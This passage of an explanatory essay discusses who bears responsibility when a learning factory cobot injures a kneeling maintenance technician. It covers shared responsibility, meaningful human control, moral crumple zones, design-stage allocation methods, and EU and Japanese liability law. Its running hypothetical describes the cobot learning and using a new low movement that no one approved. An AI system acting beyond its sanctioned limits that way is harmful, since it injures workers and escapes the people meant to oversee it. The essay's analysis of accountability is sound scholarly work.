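Simpson and Müller (2016) accept that some harms will be nobody's fault. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable care, and people don't usually conclude that building bridges is wrong. By Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's account, Simpson and Müller think a society may use a risky technology if it reduces the overall risk, minimises the risk to each person, and keeps failures as low as technology allows.

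The cobot may have made the factory safer on average by sparing other workers from heavy lifting. Under the requirement about each person, that would not justify the technician's injury if a sensor near the floor could have prevented it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers and lawyers have worked out over a long time what reasonable care means for a bridge, but have not yet done so for AI. They also worry about letting engineers set this standard, because engineers may honestly believe they did everything anyone could expect. Courts used to rely on doctors' opinions in a similar way when judging medical negligence, but have tended to stop relying on them alone. A factory could likewise ask its maintenance staff, as well as the cobot's designers, which risks are acceptable.

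### Sharing the responsibility

Another answer is that several people are each partly responsible. Political theorists have written about this "problem of many hands" since at least 1980, because large organisations also cause harm that no single member chose.

Suppose four precautions each stop half of the cobot's dangerous movements, independently of one another: a fixed boundary for the arm, a review of new movements, a rule that the cobot must stop during maintenance, and an operator with fewer machines to watch. With all four, one dangerous movement in 16 gets through. If four people each drop a different one to save time or money, each person only doubles the risk, but together they make it 16 times as high.

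Each of the four can therefore truthfully say that their decision made a limited difference. This is a reason to blame each of them less than someone who had removed every precaution alone, but it does not excuse them, especially those who knew that the other precautions were already gone. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), a paper on governing groups of people and AI agents, cites evidence from Noh that ordinary people also distribute responsibility across networks of humans and AI.

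Sharing responsibility for harm is difficult in practice. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that legal rules based on individual fault may deal badly with many small faults that add up to a large harm. People who expect to share the blame may also take less care. Sharing responsibility works better if everyone knows beforehand what they are responsible for.

### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to prevent responsibility gaps through design. Meaningful human control came from debates about weapons, but they also apply it to civilian systems such as driverless cars. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person may lack the information or the options to influence what matters. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

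The first requirement is tracking, which means that the system must respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must do so across a wide range of possible situations, not just the one that occurred. One example of failure is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It seemed to work perfectly, but it was detecting the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

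The cobot might have a similar fault. Suppose it had always slowed down when someone walked up to it, so everyone assumed it slowed down for people. If its software had instead learned to slow down for tall, upright shapes, it would not slow down for a technician on her knees. The factory's reason for slowing the arm was to protect people, whatever their posture, and the cobot's behavior would not track that reason.

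The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Philosophers use the same idea to explain why a drunk driver is to blame for a crash. The driver may have been unable to drive safely at the time, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

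In the factory, the manufacturer's engineers know that the cobot can learn new, low movements, and the maintenance planner knows where people kneel beside it. Neither knows what the other knows, so no single person understands the danger and tracing fails. The remedy might be as simple as having the engineers and the planner walk round the cobot together before anyone turns on the learning.

Neither condition requires a person to control the arm from moment to moment. A driverless train could be under meaningful human control with nobody on board, and adding an attendant might not provide that control if the attendant does not understand the train's software. This is a great advantage of the theory, because people are bad at supervising reliable machines.

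The theory leaves open whose reasons a system should track. The production manager wants faster work, and the technician wants to avoid injuring her wrists. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may disagree about which reasons are relevant, and that a system under meaningful human control can still serve bad goals. The theory also offers more guidance on avoiding a responsibility gap than on what to do once one exists. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven only partly answer who should have made sure that somebody understood the cobot if nobody did. They say that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make that check possible.

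### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" in a 2016 conference paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of the attention fell on the operators and the pilots.

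The operator of the six machines is in this position. The factory's records will show that she was supervising the cobot and had a stop button. But if she divides her attention equally, she watches each machine for only ten minutes an hour. If the arm takes 1.2 seconds to reach the technician, even an operator who was watching would have less than half the 2.7 seconds that drivers needed on average to take back control of an automated car.

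The operator is therefore responsible for a function that the machine controls. This is unfair to her and makes another accident more likely, because a company that disciplines her may think it has solved the problem. Authority without responsibility is just as harmful. The production manager had authority over the cobot's learning, but if no document makes the manager responsible for the results, the manager has little reason to ask what the cobot has learned.

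Companies could try to measure how much an operator contributes. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses information theory to estimate how much of the variation in outcomes comes from the person rather than the machine. It finds that the person's share is often small, even when they perform major functions. This measures only causal responsibility, not blame. An operator who never intervenes contributes nothing to the outcome, but she may be blameless because she had no time to act, or at fault because she was asleep.

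There is some evidence that people judge operators more harshly than machines. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about crashes in which a human and an automated car shared control. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. This supports Elish's idea for cases where both make mistakes, but it does not suggest that people blame the human regardless of the facts.

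The Tempe accident shows why the idea of a moral crumple zone needs careful use. Prosecutors charged the car's operator but not Uber, which had given her a job that people do badly. Yet she was partly at fault, because she looked away from the road. If the cobot's supervisor had noticed the unusually low swing earlier that morning and told nobody, she would also deserve some of the blame. A moral crumple zone exists when an operator takes more than her share of the blame, and working out that share requires considering how much everyone else deserves.

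### Allocating responsibility at the design stage

Designers can look for these mismatches before the machine is used. Bouzekri and colleagues extended HAMSTERS, a notation for breaking a task into a tree of smaller steps. The designers draw a separate diagram for each role that a person or the software performs, with arrows showing when a step in one triggers a step in another. A crown marks a decision that the person or the software has authority to make. A scale marks a step that carries responsibility because it either sets the expected result or affects the actual one. Analysts can compare the expected and actual results and trace any difference to the step that caused it.

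For the cobot, the crown would be beside "choose the arm's path" in the software's diagram. If the factory expects the operator to prevent collisions, a scale would be beside "stop the arm" in the operator's diagram. A designer who saw the two diagrams together might notice that the operator is responsible for the result of a decision the software makes.

Bouzekri and colleagues also apply their three concepts, functions, authority and responsibility, to the ten levels of automation. They find that the three do not move steadily from person to machine as the level rises, so a single number cannot describe them all. At level 6, where the computer acts unless the person vetoes its choice in time, they assign responsibility to the person if the person vetoes and to the computer otherwise. At levels 7 to 10, they assign all responsibility to the computer.

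Assigning responsibility to a computer may make sense in a diagram, but the technician cannot get an apology or compensation from one. Baber, Salmon and Waterson (2026), in *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems*, state that nobody can give responsibility to an AI system. Bouzekri and colleagues themselves accept that the designer of an automated system may be responsible for what it does. The safest way to use their notation would be to replace "computer" with the name of a person or company wherever a scale appears.

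They demonstrated the notation on the Game of Fifteen, in which two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and the first with three numbers that add up to 15 wins. The game has one human player and no risk of injury. A factory has many people with conflicting interests, and its diagrams would be far larger, so it is unclear whether designers would find the mismatches in them.

Waterson, Baber and colleagues (2025), in *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, suggest looking for two kinds of point in a system. At a decision point, someone or something has a choice of actions. At a responsibility point, the one who decides identifies the consequences of that decision. The case of the cobot has at least six decision points:

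| Decision point | Who decides | Consequence to identify | Could they have identified it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit where the arm may move | Manufacturer's engineers | The arm can reach someone kneeling | Yes, if they had asked about maintenance |
| Let the cobot learn during production | Production manager | It may learn a dangerous path | Yes, in general terms |
| Give one operator six machines | Production manager | Nobody watches the cobot most of the time | Yes |
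| Change the filter while the cobot runs | Maintenance planner | The technician will be within reach | Yes, if someone had mentioned the learning |
| Use the new movement | Software | The arm will pass close to the floor | No, the software considers only speed |
| Stop the arm | Operator | The technician will be hurt if it continues | Not in 1.2 seconds |

The largest gap is in the fifth row, where the software chose a new movement but nobody was assigned to consider its possible consequences. The factory could create a responsibility point there by keeping the cobot on its old path until a named engineer has checked the new one in a digital twin. If the cobot proposes three movements a week and each check takes 20 minutes, this would take the engineer an hour a week.

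Baber, Salmon and Waterson expect that introducing AI will often require new human tasks of this kind. Their example is a highway engineer who works with an AI system and confirms its maintenance schedule. But a new role can become a moral crumple zone. If the cobot proposed 200 movements a day, the engineer would soon approve them without looking, and would then take the blame for the next injury. The person at a responsibility point needs enough time and information to identify the consequences, and the authority to say no.

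These methods are at an early stage. Waterson and colleagues illustrate theirs with example experiments and list open questions, but nobody seems to have shown that such an analysis prevents accidents or helps allocate blame more fairly. *What's my role?* (2024) takes a related approach for safety-critical AI, modelling who is responsible for what during development and use. Even without better evidence, a factory would lose little by filling in a table like the one above, because every row records something investigators would want to know after an accident.

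### Who pays under European law

Legal liability does not always require blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some forms require only a simple kind of causal control, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and the opportunity to act differently. An injured technician may therefore receive compensation even if no court could fairly convict anyone. In many countries, workplace accident insurance will also pay her something without proof of fault.

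The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that enter the market or go into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Rules based on the 1985 directive continue to apply to older products. Under the new directive, the technician would have to prove that the cobot was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

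The directive counts software as a product, and it requires a court deciding whether a product is defective to consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. Its explanatory text adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. Unpredictability alone therefore does not excuse the manufacturer, whereas Matthias thought it removed the manufacturer's responsibility.

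Under the directive, if the cobot's complexity makes it excessively difficult for the technician to prove a defect, she may only have to show that one is likely. The court then presumes the defect unless the manufacturer rebuts it. The operator's failure to press the stop button does not reduce what the manufacturer owes her, but her own carelessness may. A factory that substantially modifies the cobot outside the manufacturer's control, then puts it back into service, can be liable as if it were the manufacturer.

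A small responsibility gap remains because manufacturers can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control. Member states may restrict this defence. It would be hard to use in the technician's case, because engineers have known for decades that machines which learn by trial and error sometimes learn the wrong thing.

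### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act imposes duties before an accident and does not itself give the technician a right to compensation. Most apply to systems the act classes as high-risk. They fall on providers, who develop a system or market it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, build in automatic logging, write clear instructions, monitor the system after selling it and report serious incidents. Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it has become dangerous, they must stop using it and inform the provider. Article 14 also requires human oversight.

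A deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Changes the system learns by itself do not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned for and assessed them in advance. This rule encourages providers to decide before the sale how much a machine may change through learning, which the cobot's manufacturer failed to do.

The EU has postponed these rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

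| High-risk systems | Original date | Amended date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the act, such as allocating tasks to workers based on their behaviour | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Whether a particular cobot falls into the second group depends on how the act applies alongside the Machinery Regulation, which has its own rules for machines that learn. If the accident happened in early 2027, neither group's duties would apply yet. Once they do, they could also help injured people get compensation, because under the Product Liability Directive, courts presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.

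The EU's Product Liability Directive covers claims against manufacturers and certain other businesses in the supply chain, but not an ordinary claim that the factory using the system was negligent. In 2022 the European Commission proposed separate rules to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Claims against the factory or its manager therefore depend mainly on national law.

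### A comparison with Japan

Japan's Product Liability Act of 1994 also spares injured people from proving negligence. It covers manufactured or processed movable property, which includes a cobot and the software inside it, but not software supplied separately.

In Japan, a manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at delivery. The more important difference is that in the EU, later knowledge also counts for as long as the manufacturer still controls the product, for example by supplying updates. Suppose researchers discovered a year after delivery that this type of software tends to learn low, dangerous movements, and the manufacturer never updated it. The defence would probably fail in the EU but might succeed in Japan. The technician could reply that the software's freedom to learn such movements was already a defect at delivery,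 and that engineers could have discovered it then.

### Robots as legal persons

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots a special legal status as "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. Companies already have a comparable status, as legal persons that can own property and lose lawsuits.

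The main problem with making a robot a legal person is that it has no money unless somebody gives it some. If the factory gave the cobot a fund of €50,000 and the technician's injuries cost €200,000, she would be €150,000 short, while the companies that profited from the cobot might owe nothing more. The law could require a larger fund or compulsory insurance, but it could require the owner to provide either one without making the cobot a person. Punishing a robot would not improve its behaviour either. Charisi and colleagues observe that a machine's motivation to behave ethically comes from its designers, users and regulators, so a penalty can work only if it affects one of them.

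The proposal did not succeed. A Commission expert group concluded in 2019 that such devices did not need legal personality, and the Parliament itself agreed in an October 2020 resolution. The 2024 directive places liability on people and companies. Utah went further in 2024 and prohibited its public bodies from granting legal personhood to AI.

Some researchers still see a use for AI personhood. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes the hardest case as an AI system with no identifiable human owner, perhaps built by a loose collective of programmers, where nobody can take responsibility for its behaviour. This could become a serious problem for software that moves freely between computers, but it is unlikely to arise for a cobot bolted to a factory floor, because sales records identify its buyer and seller.
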